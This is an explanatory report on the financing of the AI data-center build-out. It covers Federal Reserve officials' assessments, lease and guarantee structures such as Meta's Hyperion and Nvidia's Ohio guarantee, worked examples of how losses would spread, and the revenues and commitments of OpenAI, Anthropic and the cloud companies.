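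### Jefferson's comparison with the dot-com years

Philip Jefferson, then the Fed's vice chair, made the fullest version of the calm case in Cleveland on 21 November 2025. Jefferson (2025), in *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*, asked whether the AI boom was a repeat of the late 1990s, when investors bid up almost anything connected with the internet. He granted that share prices had risen at a similar pace. Dot-com shares gained more than 200 percent between 1996 and 1999, a little more than AI shares had gained since 2022. He then set out three differences:

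- Many dot-com firms had little or no profit, while the companies most closely identified with AI generally have established and growing earnings.
- Investors were paying much less for each dollar of those earnings than they had paid at the dot-com peak.
- More than 1,000 listed companies counted as dot-coms, and merely adding "dot-com" to a company's name could raise its share price. By one measure only about 50 listed companies were focused on AI.

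Jefferson also said that AI firms, like dot-com firms before them, had for the most part borrowed little, which made a change of mood about AI less likely to spread through credit markets. But he warned that companies had just sold large volumes of bonds to pay for AI infrastructure, and that continued borrowing could increase the losses from such a change.

Companies kept borrowing to build AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported from the Fed's November 2026 survey that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Over the same period, the sector's share of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) from nonfinancial companies rose from under 6 percent to about 31 percent. Fed governor Michael Barr expected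 the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their books by the end of the year.

The similarity that reassured Jefferson has therefore largely gone, which makes the AI boom look worse than the dot-com boom in this respect. The three differences he identified have held up better. 樊 (2026) summarized the November survey for the Chinese business news service Yicai in *美联储重磅报告* ("Major Fed report"), noting that the ratio of prices to expected earnings had fallen over the past year because earnings forecasts had risen, though the ratio was still above its historical median.

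But the earnings argument is weaker for chipmakers, because their profits come from the build-out and would shrink if it did. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 a year sells for 20 times earnings, which is not outlandish. If customers cut their orders and earnings fall to $2.50, the buyer will have paid 40 times earnings. This worry applies less to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, shopping or office software. The count of 50 firms also covers only listed companies, and Jefferson acknowledged that private markets might hide some of the enthusiasm.

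His last reason for calm was the financial system around AI, which he called sound and resilient. A year later, the Fed still mostly held this view. According to 樊's summary, banks' regulatory capital was close to its historical high and household debt was below its historical median relative to GDP. But hedge funds were using more leverage than at any time since the data began in 2013, and banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets.

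Lichtenberg reported that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-center developers, private credit vehicles, utilities and related borrowers. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, which modeled a severe recession, 22 large banks lost a combined $550 billion or so and stayed above their minimum capital requirements. To match that, the largest banks would have to lose more than half of the $1 trillion, which is hard to imagine when some of the borrowers are utilities and companies as profitable as Microsoft. An AI crash would probably also cause losses on other loans, so the comparison somewhat understates the risk to the banks. Even so, direct losses on AI lending look unlikely to bring down the biggest ones.

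### Weaker developers and signed leases

One objection to Williams is that strong hyperscalers don't make weaker developers safe. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that when developers borrow against a hyperscaler's lease, the hyperscaler's reported debt can stay low while the data center carries a lot of debt.

Williams could reply that a promise of rent from a company like Microsoft makes such a loan sound. That is true only while the lease runs, and only if the building is finished on time. The promise doesn't protect a lender whose loan outlasts the lease, or one whose tenant is a young AI company with no other business. The argument that a downturn could be absorbed also counts the hyperscalers' cash flow twice, as evidence that they can repay their own debts and that their developers' lenders are safe.

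Daly's argument has a different problem, because a signed lease binds the tenant even if nothing has been built. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that seven large technology firms had signed but that had not yet started. These leases are part of a larger set of commitments outside the firms' reported debt. We can't subtract this figure from Cook's $1.5 trillion of announced plans, because the two counts cover different things. But it suggests that companies could not cancel much of the unbuilt work without paying.

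Tenants can negotiate delays, and many leases let them leave if the developer delivers too late. The rent is also more manageable when spread over time. If the leases last 15 years on average, $1 trillion in rent comes to about $67 billion a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $790 billion a year that the data-center builders in the St. Louis study were bringing in. Those companies were already investing nearly all of that money, but in a downturn they could cut new projects and use the cash for rent.

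A hyperscaler that stops ordering chips and signing new leases can still pay its landlords and meet its other obligations, but its suppliers would lose sales, and smaller firms that had planned on more growth could run out of money. Whether those failures stay small depends on who lent to the firms, which neither Williams nor Daly addressed in the remarks Reuters published.

### Where the two sides disagree

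The two sides share more ground than the word "sides" suggests. Cook and Jefferson both warned about debt, and Schmid did not predict a crash. The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Who would bear the losses? On the calm view, mostly shareholders, rich companies and funds whose investors cannot withdraw quickly. The worried side expects some to fall on lenders who have themselves borrowed short-term, and on people who never chose to invest in AI, such as a power company's other customers.
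- Will the revenue come in time? Profitable companies can wait several years for AI to pay off. A developer with a loan payment due every quarter cannot, even if the optimists turn out to be right about the technology.
- Which earlier boom is the right comparison? Jefferson chose the dot-com shares of the 1990s. Comparisons with railways, telecoms or housing give more weight to debt and construction, though Torsten Slok, chief economist at the money manager Apollo, told clients that the data-center build-out was still less than half the size of the housing boom, according to Reuters.
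- What would the government do? If the losses are absorbable, it can let companies fail and their creditors take the loss. If they are not, or if officials fear in the moment that they are not, it may face the choice that regulators faced with Continental Illinois, and lenders who expect a rescue may already be charging too little.

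## Who owes whom in the AI build-out, and how losses would spread

When an AI company can't pay its bills, its contracts largely decide who loses money first and who loses it next. The longest version of the chain has eight links:

1. An AI developer such as OpenAI collects money from customers and investors, and owes a cloud company for computing power.
2. The cloud company, Oracle for instance, owes rent to the owner of the data center, even if the AI developer stops paying.
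3. A data-center developer finds the land, arranges the power and manages construction.
4. For each project, the developer usually sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns that one project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the lenders can seize it, but they normally have no claim on the developer's other property.
5. A chipmaker supplies the most expensive equipment. Other companies mostly owe it money, but it may have promised to cover part of a customer's debts.
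6. The lenders include banks, bond funds, insurers and private credit funds. They in turn owe money to depositors, policyholders, investors or other banks.
7. An electricity utility builds lines and substations, and sometimes a power plant, largely with borrowed money. It has to repay that money whether or not the data center ever uses the power.
8. The local community may have widened roads, laid water pipes or given up tax revenue to attract the project. It hopes for jobs and property taxes in return.

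Many data centers involve only a few of these parties. If Microsoft builds one with its own cash for its own products and the project fails, Microsoft's shareholders bear most of the loss. More parties are involved when the company that needs the computers cannot borrow cheaply. In the March 2026 draft of his Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' good credit.

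Van Nieuwerburgh also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that outside investors will supply more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' extra computing between 2025 and 2028. About 40 percent of the total would be debt, most of it private credit. But the technology companies put much of their own money into chips, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power equipment. He therefore expects debt to fund 70 to 80 percent of those buildings and equipment.

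### How a weak borrower leans on a strong one

A little-known developer with Microsoft as a tenant on a 15-year lease can borrow at something closer to Microsoft's interest rate. The New York Fed's advisers discussed this anchor-tenant model. Van Nieuwerburgh sees a weakness in it, because hyperscalers also own many data centers. If demand falls, they may move their work into those and let their leases on the others run out.

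A take-or-pay contract does a similar job for suppliers. The buyer pays for an agreed amount of power, chips or computing even if it uses less, so the supplier can borrow to build a plant before the first delivery. In 2025, for example, Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for. The rule protects other customers from paying for unused power lines, but only if the data center stays in business or leaves enough money to cover what it owes.

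With a residual value guarantee, a financially strong company promises to pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a future date. 樊, summarizing the Fed's November report, writes that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI, often give such guarantees on chips that serve as collateral for a customer's loan. Lenders would otherwise hesitate, because chips lose value quickly and unpredictably. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this lending with aircraft leasing, but an airliner has a much longer working life than a chip. A chipmaker is also an unusual guarantor, because each better chip it releases lowers the value of the old ones it has guaranteed.

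### Meta's Hyperion data center

Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a Meta data center project in Louisiana that will cost around $30 billion and combines short leases with a residual value guarantee. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025.

Debt covers about 90 percent of the project's cost, so a 10 percent fall in the project's value would wipe out the owners' stake. A company with so little of its own money at risk would normally get a poor credit rating, but Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta's rating, because Meta's promises back it.

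Meta wanted flexibility and the lenders wanted twenty years of rent, so they compromised on five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 until the debt matures in 2049. Every four years, Meta can leave some or all of the campus. The part it leaves then goes up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price falls short of a guaranteed minimum.

Under American accounting rules, Meta does not yet record either the future rent or the guarantee as a liability. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two is certain to come due, since Meta will either stay and pay rent or leave and trigger the guarantee. This slightly overstates the case, because the guarantee costs Meta nothing if it leaves and the campus sells well. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation from a company filing, which is that payments under the guarantee "are not probable".

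Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will bear through higher rent, will exceed $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it like a fast-growing software company and might value it less highly if it reported debts like a builder's.

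Hyperion's lenders have two promises from Meta, and serious financial trouble at the company would put both in doubt. Such trouble seems remote given Meta's profits, but the same contract with a weaker tenant would be much riskier.

### When a supplier pays its own customer

Circular financing can make a supplier's finances look better than they are. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and reports a profit of about $7 billion. In substance, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in the developer.

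If the developer fails, its shares become worthless and the chipmaker loses the $3 billion. The chipmaker's shareholders could lose much more. If they had valued the company at 25 times its profits and expected the $7 billion every year, that one customer accounted for $175 billion of its market value. Judge's essay, in the Capital Ethiopia version (2026), describes the rising phase of this process as a feedback loop between valuations and investment. Higher share prices make it easier to fund customers, whose orders then help to justify the share prices.

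Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and this causes little alarm because most buyers repay from wages that don't depend on the carmaker. AI deals are also safe enough if the developer's revenue comes from customers outside the circle, so the amount of that revenue matters more than whether the deals are circular.

Guarantees make circular financing more dangerous because they bring in lenders. On 17 August 2026, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus that SB Energy is building and for which OpenAI is to pay the rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia would have to pay if specified tenants became insolvent or persistently failed to pay. Nvidia is not yet exposed to the full amount because the guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin. It then shrinks over 20 years.

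Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI and sells the kind of chips such a campus needs. If OpenAI got into serious trouble, Nvidia could lose money on its stake, lose future orders and have to honor the guarantee, all at about the same time.

### What the Fed counted in November

The Fed's Financial Stability Report is a twice-yearly survey of weaknesses in the US financial system. The edition of 13 November 2026 has a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg found no such section in the five previous editions. The Fed calls the activity it counts "advanced computing", and most of its data run to 28 October.

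| What the Fed measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Over $680 billion (all of 2023: $130 billion) |
| Share of investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies | About 31% (2023: under 6%) |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven large firms have signed but that have not begun | Over $1 trillion |
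| The same firms' guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | Close to $1 trillion |

The seven firms are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The $1.1 trillion leaves out private credit, which the Fed could not measure well. If most of the $680 billion was public debt, more than half of the public debt outstanding is less than a year old.

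According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed warned that large technology companies may absorb losses from the weaker firms they support. Their exposure would then be larger than it appears on their balance sheets.

It is tempting to add the $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts to the firms' debts. The Fed warned against comparing the two directly, partly because its $3 trillion is undiscounted, meaning that a dollar due in 2045 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. If a company owes total rent *R* in equal yearly payments over *T* years, and the interest rate is *r*, the rent is worth this much today:

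(*R*/*T*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) / *r*

At an interest rate of 6 percent, $1 trillion of rent paid over 15 years has a present value of about $650 billion, or about $580 billion if payments start two years later. Companies record a bond at roughly the amount borrowed, without the future interest, so adding $1 trillion of rent to $1 trillion of bonds overstates the total.

Discounting solves only part of the problem. A company that has ordered chips will receive them for its money and may earn something from them. A guarantee may never cost anything. Adding up obligations across the chain can also count the same building twice, as the tenant's lease and as the developer's loan, even though the rent repays the loan.

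Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter that uses Anthropic's Claude to prepare its work, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven firms' filings for mid-2026. It got $3.18 trillion, close to the roughly $3.07 trillion it read off the Fed's chart. The total consisted of $1.14 trillion of leases not yet begun, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Guarantees were only about 4 percent of the total, or about 7 percent including Nvidia's later promise in Ohio. Alphabet alone had $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content.

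Most of the $3 trillion that the seven companies have committed is for things they ordered themselves, not for rescuing weaker companies. But 4 percent probably understates how much they support others. When Oracle leases a data center and rents the computing power to OpenAI, the lease counts as Oracle's own commitment. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, so the lease works much like a guarantee of OpenAI. The filings don't show whose computing needs each lease serves, and the true share could be several times higher.

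Accounts of the report differ on the seven firms' recorded debt. EconoTimes says it was already above $800 billion by the middle of 2026, but Barr, citing the report in Milan on 16 November, expected it to pass that level by the end of the year. Barr's words deserve more weight than a news summary, though he and EconoTimes may be counting different things as debt. Either way, the total was probably close to $800 billion. Barr also said that the other commitments have grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

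The Fed's report also includes a survey of people who work in financial markets, which New York Fed staff conduct (Federal Reserve, *5. Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*). In September and October 2026, 87 percent of the 23 people surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The share was 50 percent of 20 people in spring 2026, and 30 percent in autumn 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The second most common answer in the latest survey was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, which 52 percent named.

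Twenty of 23 people named AI, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The rise is too large to dismiss, even in such a small group. But the answers covered several worries, including high share prices, cyberattacks that use AI, and complicated financing, so we can't conclude that 87 percent feared a chain of defaults on data centers.

### A $10 billion data center whose tenant stops paying

This example uses invented numbers and ignores interest. A special purpose vehicle builds a data center for $10 billion, with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. Of the loans, $6 billion is senior debt, which the vehicle has to repay first. The other $2 billion is junior debt from a private credit fund, which borrowed $1 billion of that from a bank. The data center's only tenant is an AI developer.

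A chipmaker has guaranteed the data center's value at $8 billion. If the tenant defaults and the data center sells for less, the chipmaker pays the lenders the difference. A utility has also spent $1 billion on a small power plant and new lines. The tenant has promised to pay the utility $100 million a year for ten years, whether or not it uses the power, and has put down a $200 million deposit. After two years, the tenant goes bankrupt.

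Suppose first that the tenant lost out to its competitors and the rest of the industry is healthy. Another AI company buys the data center, but for only $4.5 billion because the chips are no longer new. The chipmaker pays the remaining $3.5 billion, so the lenders get all their money back. The owners lose their $2 billion. The site stands idle for a year before the new company takes over the power contract, and the deposit covers the $100 million the utility lost.

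Now suppose the tenant failed because demand for AI computing fell everywhere. The data center sells for only $3 billion, to a buyer who removes the chips and leaves the building empty. The chipmaker owes the lenders $5 billion, but its sales have collapsed and it has given many similar guarantees, so it goes bankrupt too and pays 20 cents on the dollar, or $1 billion.

The lenders recover $4 billion of their $8 billion. All of it goes to the senior lenders, who lose $2 billion, while the private credit fund loses its entire $2 billion. The fund still owes the bank $1 billion. If the fund has no other assets, the bank loses that money even though it never lent to the data center.

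The utility is still due $800 million in payments over eight years and holds a deposit of $200 million. If it finds no other use for the plant and lines, it is $600 million short. Its regulator might make the utility's shareholders bear half of that and let the utility recover the rest from its remaining customers. With 500,000 customers, that would be $600 each, or $60 a year for ten years.

| Who loses | Healthy industry, sound guarantor | Industry slump, weakened guarantor |
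|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Guarantor | $3.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders | Nothing | $4 billion |
| Utility's shareholders | Nothing | $300 million |
| Utility's other customers | Nothing | $300 million |

The sale price is only $1.5 billion lower in the slump, but the lenders lose $4 billion instead of nothing. The whole loss is due to the guarantor's weakness, since a sound chipmaker would have paid the full $5 billion even in the slump.

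The utility lost money because the slump left nobody who wanted to run the site. A stronger chipmaker would not have helped it, because the guarantee covered the loans and not the power contract. How the utility's customers fared would depend on the size of the deposit and on whether a new factory or another data center could use the power.

With its profits, Nvidia could manage a payment of $3.5 billion. The cap on its Ohio guarantee is 30 times as large, though Nvidia would owe that much only if almost everything there went wrong. The chipmaker's bankruptcy in the example is therefore an extreme case. It is easier to imagine a guarantor paying in full but canceling orders and investments to raise the cash, which would put pressure on its suppliers and the start-ups it had been funding.

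### How much of the chain is documented

Company filings and the Fed's figures leave little doubt that the big contracts exist and that weaker companies rely on them to borrow. The finances of the strongest companies are also fairly well known. *Financing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the St. Louis Fed paper that is the source of the November figures on debt and cash flow, supports the view that these companies could honor their guarantees in an ordinary downturn.

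Much less is public about what happens after the first lender takes a loss. The Fed names the groups that hold the riskier debt and equity but doesn't say how much each holds. The groups are high-yield bond funds, life insurers, other private debt vehicles, and business development companies, which are investment funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized businesses. The $1 trillion total for banks also doesn't show how much they have lent to private credit funds that then lent the money to data centers, as the bank in the example did.

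Some of these lenders were already under pressure for other reasons. According to 樊's summary, the share prices of business development companies had recently fallen, and funds were still limiting how much investors could withdraw. These limits prevent a run on the fund, but they also leave investors stuck with losses and may make it harder to raise new money. Life insurers, which can usually wait longer than banks for a loan to recover, were highly leveraged by historical standards.

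Van Nieuwerburgh found signs that investors now see data centers as riskier property. He estimated that the beta of listed companies that own data centers, meaning the percentage their shares tend to move when the market moves by 1 percent, rose from about 0.5 in earlier periods to around 1 in recent years. Over the past three years, their shares moved as closely with non-AI shares as with AI shares. Investors who bought them as a steady alternative to technology shares would probably be disappointed in a crash. This doesn't show that losses on data centers would cause losses elsewhere, since shares also move together when interest rates change or investors become nervous.

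He also cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader (2026) that some lenders make data-center mortgages in order to sell them. Lenders who plan to sell a loan within months have less reason to ask whether the tenant will still be paying in ten years. He nevertheless writes that it would be premature to call the sector a systemic risk in the sense of past credit booms, and that researchers should ask under what conditions it could become one.

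The market for credit default swaps offers a different kind of evidence about Nvidia. A credit default swap is insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. As a rough rule, the premium equals the yearly chance of default times the share of the debt that lenders would lose. If cover on Nvidia cost 0.5 percent a year and lenders expected to lose 60 percent in a default, the implied chance of default would be about 0.8 percent a year. (These are also invented numbers.)

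The rise in the price of this insurance that The Next Web mentioned is weak evidence that Nvidia might fail, because a premium can double and still be very low. A bank that has lent to several of the small cloud companies Nvidia backs may also be unable to buy insurance on any of them and buy it on Nvidia instead, which would push up the price even if nobody thought Nvidia was more likely to fail. The rise is consistent with lenders treating Nvidia as tied to its customers, but doesn't prove that they do.

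The power company and the town that Schmid mentioned in Omaha are the least documented part of the chain. Ohio's rule shows that regulators take the risk to utility customers seriously. In most states, regulators can also let a utility spread the cost of an approved power plant over all its customers, so households could end up paying if a data center failed. How much they would pay is conjecture, because it depends on the contract, the deposit and the regulator, and the AI build-out has not yet produced a well-known case of a large data center failing and leaving its neighbors to pay.

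Van Nieuwerburgh cites a study by Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), which found that state and local subsidies, often exemptions from sales tax on equipment, meaningfully influence where companies build. A town or state that gave up tax revenue in exchange for future growth could lose more than it gained, even if every lender were repaid. At PORTS-Pike, the power plants are a separate part of the project, and the commitments of the seven companies the Fed counted don't include them. SB Energy says it has signed no agreement with any government body on how to fund the plants.

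## Whether AI revenue will arrive in time to pay the debts

Guarantees and leases cause losses only if somebody in the chain runs short of money, which depends largely on how much revenue AI brings in, and when. Judge points out that this is a separate question from whether AI is useful. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026) likewise concludes that the technology "may succeed while the financing fails".

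Suppose lenders put $8 billion into a $10 billion data center, revenue grows too slowly to repay them, and a new owner buys the site out of bankruptcy for $4 billion. The new owner has the same computers and less than half the cost to recover, so it can cut prices and still make a profit. Customers get cheaper AI and the site may be busy for years, but the original lenders have lost at least $4 billion.

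### Money spent now, revenue later

The New York Fed's advisers asked in May 2026 whether this mismatch was creating a new kind of "duration risk" in lending to technology companies. The term usually refers to bonds. The longer investors must wait for their money, the more a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. With AI, nobody knows how long the wait will be. According to the minutes, the advisers discussed how long people took to understand and benefit from earlier transformative technologies, and what a similar wait would mean for today's financing. They also raised the resale value of data centers, which affects how much lenders recover if AI revenue arrives too late to repay the loans.

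The members' hardest question was probably how much demand would remain if AI developers charged enough to cover all their costs. A developer can sell below cost for a while if its investors cover the difference, but its sales then overstate what people would buy at the higher price. AI might become an essential service whose sellers can charge that much, or competition might keep prices low even if the technology is useful. Members mentioned companies that had used up a year's budget for tokens, the units of text (roughly a word each) by which developers meter AI use. Those companies clearly wanted AI, but there was a limit to what they would pay for it.

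A small test came in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting subscribers on flat-rate plans run high-volume agents made by other companies. (Agents are programs that can work on a task for hours by themselves.) Some subscribers' computing had cost ten to fifty times what their fees covered, and they now had to pay by use. In RealClearMarkets' *AI's 'Horrible Economics' Aren't the Problem, But the Plumbing Might Be*, Richard Roberts, an economist and former Fed official, described this as the correction of a pricing mistake. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent that quarter, so the change evidently didn't drive away many customers. But the change affected only some of them, and the growth had other causes.

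### What a $10 billion data center has to earn

A simplified example shows how much depends on timing. The numbers are assumptions:

- Chips cost $6 billion, last five years and are then worthless.
- Buildings and power equipment cost $4 billion and last twenty years.
- The owner borrows $8 billion at 7 percent interest.
- Electricity, staff and repairs cost $0.5 billion a year.

The revenue needed per year, in billions of dollars, is the yearly wear on the chips and buildings, plus interest, plus running costs:

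6/5 + 4/20 + (0.07 × 8) + 0.5 = 2.46

So the owner has to take in about $2.46 billion a year, almost a quarter of what the site cost, to break even. At that level, the owner earns nothing on its own $2 billion. This calculation assumes the debt stays at $8 billion, although interest would fall as the owner repaid it.

| What changes | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.46 billion |
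| Chips last six years | $2.26 billion |
| Chips sell for a fifth of their cost after five years | $2.22 billion |
| Chips last only three years | $3.26 billion |
| Site earns half the planned revenue for two years | $3.28 billion in each of the next three |
| Site earns nothing for two years | $4.10 billion in each of the next three |
| Site earns nothing for two years and chips last three | $9.78 billion in the one year left |

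A three-year chip life raises the required revenue by a third, and a complete two-year delay raises it by two-thirds because the chips age while the owner waits for customers. These figures assume that running costs continue during the delay, which slightly overstates the cost, but they leave out interest on the money the owner would have to borrow in the meantime.

A delay does much less damage if it comes before the owner buys the chips. Two years' interest on $3.2 billion borrowed for the buildings, plus two years of the buildings' life, comes to about $0.85 billion. Spread over the chips' five working years, this raises the required revenue to only about $2.63 billion. Ordering chips late is therefore one of an owner's best protections, if its contracts allow it.

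A site can also pay its lenders on time without breaking even. If the owner repays the $8 billion in equal installments over 15 years, each year's payment, including interest, is about $0.88 billion. With running costs, the site needs only $1.38 billion a year to stay out of default. A site that took in $1.8 billion a year would look healthy to its lenders for five years while falling far short of the $2.46 billion a year it needed to break even. After those five years, it would have about $2.1 billion saved, but it would still owe $6.2 billion and need $6 billion for new chips.

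A shorter loan would expose the problem sooner, but it would also cause more defaults among sites that only needed time. Roberts points to Oracle as an extreme case of long borrowing. The company partly funds its AI build-out with bonds, some of which mature in the 2060s. But those lenders have a claim on Oracle as a whole, so they depend more on the company's survival than on any particular chips.

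### How long the chips will last

Alphabet's accounts generally assume that servers and networking equipment last six years, while Judge gives an AI chip three to five. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65 percent of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went into such equipment, close to the split in the example. Alphabet's capital spending (its spending on long-lived equipment and buildings) was $51.4 billion that quarter. If about $33 billion of that went on servers and networks, the yearly cost of the quarter's purchases would be about $5.6 billion spread over six years, or $11.1 billion over three.

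A chip's economic life ends when it no longer earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if it still works perfectly. A shortage of computing prolongs that life, and better chips shorten it. Suppose new chips do the same work as those in the example for half the price. A new site would then cost $7 billion, and if its owner also borrowed 80 percent, it would break even at about $1.69 billion in revenue a year. Once enough such sites opened, the older one could charge no more than they did, and it would fall $0.77 billion short of breaking even every year.

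The older site's owner would still keep it open, because $1.69 billion is much more than the $0.5 billion it costs to run. The lenders would probably also prefer some income to none. So a site can lose money for years and still compete with the new ones, which helps explain why prices can stay low after a building boom.

Computing was still scarce in late 2026. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that computing rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers willing to pay that premium will probably rent older chips too, so Judge's estimate of three to five years may be too pessimistic for now. But lenders need a good resale price most when borrowers are failing, and by then the shortage may well have ended.

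Loans secured on chips make this worse. CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds, has borrowed billions this way, according to Chicago Policy Review. A lender willing to lend up to 80 percent of the chips' market value could lend $4 billion against chips worth $5 billion. If chip prices then fell by 20 percent, the limit would drop to $3.2 billion and the borrower may have to find $0.8 billion immediately. It might have to sell chips to raise the money, which could start the kind of forced selling that Judge fears.

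### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI ended November 2026 with a revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources. A run rate projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so $4 billion in one month gives a run rate of $48 billion. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate.

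OpenAI's growth may not be over, despite two flat months. Revenue rose by about 50 percent in the quarter before them, and the sources partly blamed the pause on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2, which a better model could fix. OpenAI also told Fortune that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The pause is still a worry for anyone relying on growth to repay debts. *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth", 2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that in October OpenAI expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. ChatGPT has passed 100 million paying users, but advertising, one of the company's newer hopes for growth, makes up only about 6 percent of revenue.

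Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company filed them with the US securities regulator ahead of its public share sale in November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which is still extremely fast.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
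|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Money available | Over $130 billion | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | About $750 billion | $895.4 billion |

OpenAI's revenue in the table is calculated from 虎嗅网's statement that Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much. The loss comes from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The cash and commitments come from the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* ("OpenAI's annualized revenue 20% below internal target as of November") (박, 2026).

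On these figures, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. It expects to use $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, so its $130 billion would last about three years at that pace. But its computing commitments run to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over three or four years, they come to $190 billion to $250 billion a year, four or five times its current run rate. To meet them, OpenAI needs very rapid growth, a lot more money from investors, or suppliers who agree to wait.

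Anthropic was much closer to covering its costs. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, its profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. So its customers already pay far more than the computing that serves them costs. Whether they will cover Anthropic's full costs depends on how long it has to keep spending this much on new models, and it probably can't stop while its rivals continue.

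Anthropic's commitments are still large. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has enough money to get through that year, especially after raising $81 billion from its share sale. In later years it will depend more on its customers, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that contracts let many of them cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to companies that agree to minimum spending over several years.

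### What the hyperscalers earn and spend

Cloud companies are selling much more computing than a year ago. Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $46.0 billion at its cloud business, AWS, up 39 percent, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Microsoft's Azure took in about $33.2 billion, up 48 percent, and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, up 103 percent, according to 樊. Together, the three took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

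Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan about $590 billion of capital spending in 2026. If all of it needed to earn revenue at the same rate as the example site, they would need about $145 billion of extra revenue a year. Their cloud revenue has just grown by a little more than that. The comparison is rough, because new data centers take time to open and Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites. But it suggests the spending isn't wildly out of proportion to sales growth, as long as that growth continues.

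But some of these sales are to AI developers who are spending their investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic had total costs of about $41 billion in the third quarter. Even if they had paid all of it to the three clouds, more than 60 percent of cloud revenue would have come from other customers. However, $41 billion is slightly more than the growth in quarterly cloud revenue over the year. The two developers don't account for all of that growth, because they also have to pay staff and other suppliers, but we can't tell from these totals how much came from customers outside AI. The same problem affects future orders. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which can collect in full only if Anthropic keeps growing.

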